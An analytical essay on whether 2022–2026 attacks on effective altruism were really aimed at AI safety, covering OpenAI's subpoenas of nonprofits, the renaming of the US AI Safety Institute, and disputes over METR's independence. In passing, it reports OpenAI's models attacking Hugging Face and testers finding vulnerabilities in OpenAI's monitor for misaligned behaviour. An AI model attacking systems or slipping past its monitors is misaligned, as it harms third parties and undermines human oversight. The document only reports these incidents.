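| Close ties to EA | Anthropic and EA-funded safety groups: attacks since 2022, fiercest in 2026 | GiveWell and malaria charities: one burst of mockery, no lasting campaign |
| Few or no ties to EA | Hinton and Bengio: mostly open disagreement. Conservative advocates of AI rules: accusations of being an EA front | The San Francisco Foundation and the campaign group Ekō: subpoenas from OpenAI |

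### Bednets and fishing nets

Marc Andreessen once attacked bednets, EA's best-known cause. A few months after his 2023 manifesto, he seized on a 2021 study of Africans using bednets to catch fish and called the nets a "triple threat," according to The Intrinsic Perspective's *Why is it so hard to know if you're helping?* Bednet donors replied that saving lives is good.

The New York Times had already reported in 2015 that people were fishing with bednets, and an academic review in 2011 had found claims of misuse poorly supported. The damage to fisheries is still largely theoretical. If a tenth of the nets were used for fishing and the usual estimate of $4,000 per life saved didn't account for this, the true cost would be about $4,400, which would hardly discredit the charities.

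Andreessen's complaint probably grew out of the quarrel over AI. An article quoted in the online discussion *Effective Altruists vs. Effective Accelerationalists* pointed out that his firm had many AI investments, that he had sided with the accelerationists, and that bednets had long symbolized the movement they opposed. The philosopher Leif Wenar had no such quarrel when he criticized EA's charities in a 2024 Wired essay, which Andreessen also shared. Wenar asked how much credit a donor deserves for saving a child when other people invented the net.

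GiveWell has nonetheless reported raising $415 million in one recent year. Open Philanthropy gave it an average of $100 million a year from 2023 to 2025, so most of the money apparently came from other donors. Donors were therefore not shunning the charity, although we can't tell from the total how many of them work in technology.

Many people distinguished EA's charity work from its concern with AI risk. Soon after the OpenAI crisis, a reader of Astral Codex Ten described a common feeling that EA was fine when it was about saving more lives per dollar, but "the whole turn towards AI doomerism sucks." Another reader liked bednets because it was easy to check that they did some good. The blog is friendly to EA, so its readers' views may not represent those of investors.

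Officials made the same distinction in September 2026, at least by omission. As Scribner explained, the Trump administration argued that the view of AI safety associated with EA would let China get ahead. The administration had cut spending on malaria abroad in 2025, but as part of general cuts to foreign aid. EA's farm-animal charities seem to have attracted even less attention from the industry than its bednet charities.

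### Scientists and scholars outside the movement

Hinton and Bengio are hard to dismiss as products of EA. They shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for research that led to today's AI, and they began warning the public about it in 2023, late in long careers. In October 2023 LeCun accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of corporate lobbying. He disagreed with Hinton and Bengio too, but he thought they were giving the lobbyists ammunition rather than lobbying themselves.

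In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen was ruder about people who build AI while warning about it, whatever their view of effective altruism. He quoted the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

Even Bengio's case isn't a perfectly clean test, because EA funders are hard to avoid in research on catastrophic risk. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025 to design safer AI, took money from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

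AI ethics is further from effective altruism than AI safety is. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and sort them into safety, ethics or a mixture. About 83% of the collaborations they measured were between authors in the same category. Keywords may exaggerate the division, since people who study the same problem can describe it differently. But the fields also have different histories, with effective altruism heavily influencing safety research and ethics drawing on critical theory and the social study of technology.

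The ethics researchers faced hostility even though they had no EA money. Andreessen listed "tech ethics" among his enemies in 2023, and Trump's order against "woke AI" rejected much of what they had worked for. But they were accused of political bias, so their case doesn't show how the industry would have treated a field that warned of catastrophe without EA's help.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 Elon Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring, and the company suspected that other critics were working with him. It subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* names several of them, including Encode, which was sponsoring SB 53; the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped found and Musk had once funded; the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity;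 and Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses. OpenAI thus subpoenaed groups in every cell of the table except EA's charities.

A sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduced the subpoena's nine requests for documents, none of which mentioned effective altruism. Most concerned Musk, or Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. One covered all of Encode's funding sources, and another covered all its documents about SB 53.

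Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, publicly defended the subpoena. He said Encode had quickly filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that it was odd for a safety group to take Musk's side. Kwon called subpoenas a routine part of a lawsuit and said lawyers start with broad requests that they expect to negotiate down. He denied that the company was punishing Encode over SB 53, which he said OpenAI hadn't opposed.

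Musk owns a competing AI company, so OpenAI could fairly ask whether he was paying its critics. Even thezvi, who called the episode "lawfare," accepted the request about Musk's donations. But OpenAI also asked for every document Encode had about a state bill, which it didn't need in order to find out who funded the group. Calvin said that Musk had never funded Encode and that OpenAI didn't answer Encode's written objection. If OpenAI had needed the documents, it could have asked a judge to make Encode hand them over.

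OpenAI also subpoenaed Tyler Johnston and his group, the Midas Project, though he said neither was involved in Musk's lawsuit. Kwon replied that they had campaigned for the same outcome as Musk. Johnston complained that full compliance would have given OpenAI a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. He already had this reason to distrust the industry when he studied the September 2026 backlash a year later.

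Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great," though he might be risking his career by saying so (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Zeff that OpenAI seemed to imagine a conspiracy led by Musk, even though much of the safety community is critical of Musk's own company. The mix of recipients supports Steinhauser's reading, because a company targeting effective altruists would not have started with a San Francisco community foundation.

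### An institute loses the word "safety"

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Its head of safety, Paul Christiano, was a researcher long associated with EA, but the institute's remit was much wider than EA's concerns. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that for too long people had used "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, but he didn't mention effective altruism.

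Much of the work survived. The center still had to test models for "demonstrable risks," such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also had to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which was a new task. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a real shift from long-term risk to speed and competitiveness.

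Both readings have some support. The department's examples didn't include loss of control over AI, the danger EA's donors worry about most, but the administration kept the parts of safety that it could treat as security. Lutnick's words suggest that he disliked regulation, and perhaps anything that sounded like content moderation, but not that he had a philosophy in mind.

### The trouble with METR

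Critics did have effective altruism in mind when they attacked METR, which tests AI models. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access an employee has. Barrabi (2026), in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, objected to the METR staff's supposed views on open borders and pronouns, and traced the organization's roots to leading EA figures.

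Other reporters found conflicts of interest that matter more than pronouns. METR investigated the incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies told Curi that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well qualified to test models.

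METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it extensive free access to their models. Some of its funders, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, have no particular connection to EA, but others do, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Bass (2026), a critic posting on X, claimed to have found an indirect financial link from Anthropic to METR. According to Bass, Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures foundation, where their value grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and Good Ventures then supported the organizations that fund METR. Bass therefore described METR as being "on Anthropic's payroll." That phrase is misleading, because Anthropic doesn't fund METR, and METR's published list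 of donors doesn't name Good Ventures. But people are right to want to know whether a tester's funders own a stake in the company it tests.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) also answered no, but without the complaints about "wokeness." METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges was demanding stricter oversight of AI, which an enemy of AI safety would be unlikely to do.

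METR does publish findings that a laboratory might prefer to keep quiet. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models for misaligned behavior, and found several new vulnerabilities. But this doesn't answer Bass's complaint, which is about Anthropic.

### Worried about AI, but not about to join

Several prominent critics of EA also fear AI, which suggests that their target was not AI safety as a whole. Altman called EA deeply flawed in 2023 but backed Amodei's call for a slower pace in 2026. Steve Bannon wants strict rules for AI but has little in common with the Oxford philosophers who founded EA. The hosts of *All-In*, David Sacks's podcast, spent part of an episode in late 2025 attacking safety advocates, yet repeatedly agreed that the existential risk from AI is real.

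The Trump administration also changed its mind about some dangers of AI. In May 2026, after a year of fighting regulation, the White House was considering government review of AI models before their release. The Verge's *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (2026) attributed the change partly to Anthropic's Mythos model, which made security officials fear that enemies would use American AI for attacks, and partly to Sacks losing his post. By September Trump was again calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax. This was compatible with worrying about attacks, since a hostile government using a capable model is a different danger from a model that nobody controls.

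Much of the argument that month was about who should do the testing. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the top companies. Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. A former Trump adviser wanted the programmer John Carmack to step in. These proposals may not be practical, but people who thought AI was harmless would have had no reason to make them, so it is more likely that they disliked the people in the safety field than that they disliked safety itself.

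### One side drops the name as the other spreads it

After FTX collapsed, some people who had called themselves effective altruists began to say they were "EA adjacent." Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term." Fortune (2025) had reported that February that Anthropic had quietly hired her husband, Holden Karnofsky, to help with its safety strategy. An Anthropic employee wrote online that the company was far more influenced by EA than almost any other large firm, but far less than a real EA organization.

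A person can share a movement's ideas without wanting to answer for its members, so this isn't necessarily concealment, though some effective altruists call it that. The career of Amodei's husband isn't evidence of her beliefs either. *The soul of EA is in trouble* suggests that the change also came about because organizations that now focus mainly on AI want large political alliances, and a niche philosophy is a poor basis for them. It accepts that this can make sense but warns that EA's organizations are going too far.

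Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, while Sacks was denouncing a "Doomer Industrial Complex." The timing was a coincidence, or nearly so, since the organization's leaders had debated a new name that February, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). They said they increasingly worked with donors other than Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and that people confused them with better-known organizations. The announcement doesn't mention effective altruism.

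The evidence supports the first reason. *One of the world’s most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025) reports that the organization had directed more than $100 million from other donors in 2024 and over twice that in 2025. It also calls the organization's link with EA inescapable. The organization may still have wanted to escape that link, but it would have had little to gain by saying so. When it changed its name, it also stopped presenting all its grants in one shared database and gave each fund its own featured grants, which probably makes it harder for critics to trace its funding.

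Those critics, meanwhile, were linking a wide range of people and projects to effective altruism (EA). After the OpenAI crisis, VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security* stated that all the outside directors had EA connections, although Adam D'Angelo's amounted to little more than knowing Moskovitz. Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, blamed EA for the "constitution" Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude. That connection was real, since Amanda Askell, the philosopher who led the work, has old ties to the movement.

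Journalists came under suspicion too. The Tarbell Center, which has EA-linked donors, pays for reporters to cover AI at established newsrooms. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported accelerationists' complaint that the newsrooms were in effect accepting free labor from people with an ideology to promote. Readers should know who pays a reporter's salary, but the source of the funding doesn't make the reporter's stories false.

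The boldest use of the label was against conservatives. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* argued that EA money was behind Humans First's campaign for AI rules, and that institutions with no meaningful conservative representation would end up writing and enforcing the standards. That is a legitimate concern for a conservative legislator. Conservatives and effective altruists also overlap, since at least one member of Humans First is both. But once supporting AI rules is enough to make someone a suspected effective altruist, it is hard to tell from an attack on "EA" what the attacker dislikes.

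### What the money can and can't prove

The critics are right that EA and AI safety are linked. EA donors paid for much of the field when hardly anyone else would, and people they funded went on to advise legislators and test models. A researcher quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* complained that Washington had "skipped entirely over" research into whether there was any risk. In this view, constant repetition by well-funded groups had made catastrophe seem likely before anyone had shown that it was.

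Funding can distort a field in this way. Suppose researchers ran 100 tests on a harmless model and five gave false alarms. If donors publicized only those five and none of the 95 reassuring results, the public would get the wrong impression even if every researcher were honest.

The remedy is to look at all 100 tests and repeat the alarming ones. Knowing who paid for research is a good reason to check it, but isn't enough to predict whether it will hold up. The same applies to reassuring research paid for by AI companies. Some of the evidence also comes from sources that it embarrasses, such as OpenAI, which disclosed six new incidents involving its models in September 2026. EA's donors didn't invent these incidents, although the incidents don't show that AI will kill everyone.

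### The target in each period

In 2022 and most of 2023, the accelerationists and Andreessen were mainly attacking caution about AI. EA took much of the abuse because it was the most visible group urging that caution, but Andreessen didn't name the movement in either of his two essays.

EA itself came closest to being the target between November 2023 and early 2024. Investors blamed it for the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman, founders were told to keep its members off their boards, and critics even objected to its funding of malaria bednets. Someone could join in the criticism that winter and still believe that AI was dangerous, as Altman apparently did.

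The companies that fought SB 1047 later in 2024 were opposing the bill itself. They rarely mentioned EA in public, and Hinton and Bengio's support for the bill did not soften their objections. Some commentators did want to discredit the movement behind the bill, but the companies would probably have fought the same text if a consumer group had written it.

By 2025 the target had widened. OpenAI demanded documents from groups with no interest in existential risk, and the administration no longer wanted the word "safety" in a government agency's name. These groups and officials had in common that they might get in the way of a company or the administration's plans.

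In 2026 officials attacked EA by name more than ever, but their target was the demand to slow AI down. They applied the label to Anthropic, METR and Trump's own supporters, but left malaria charities alone. They rejected fears of losing control of AI and the people best known for raising them. They still accepted some kinds of AI safety, since the government kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons.
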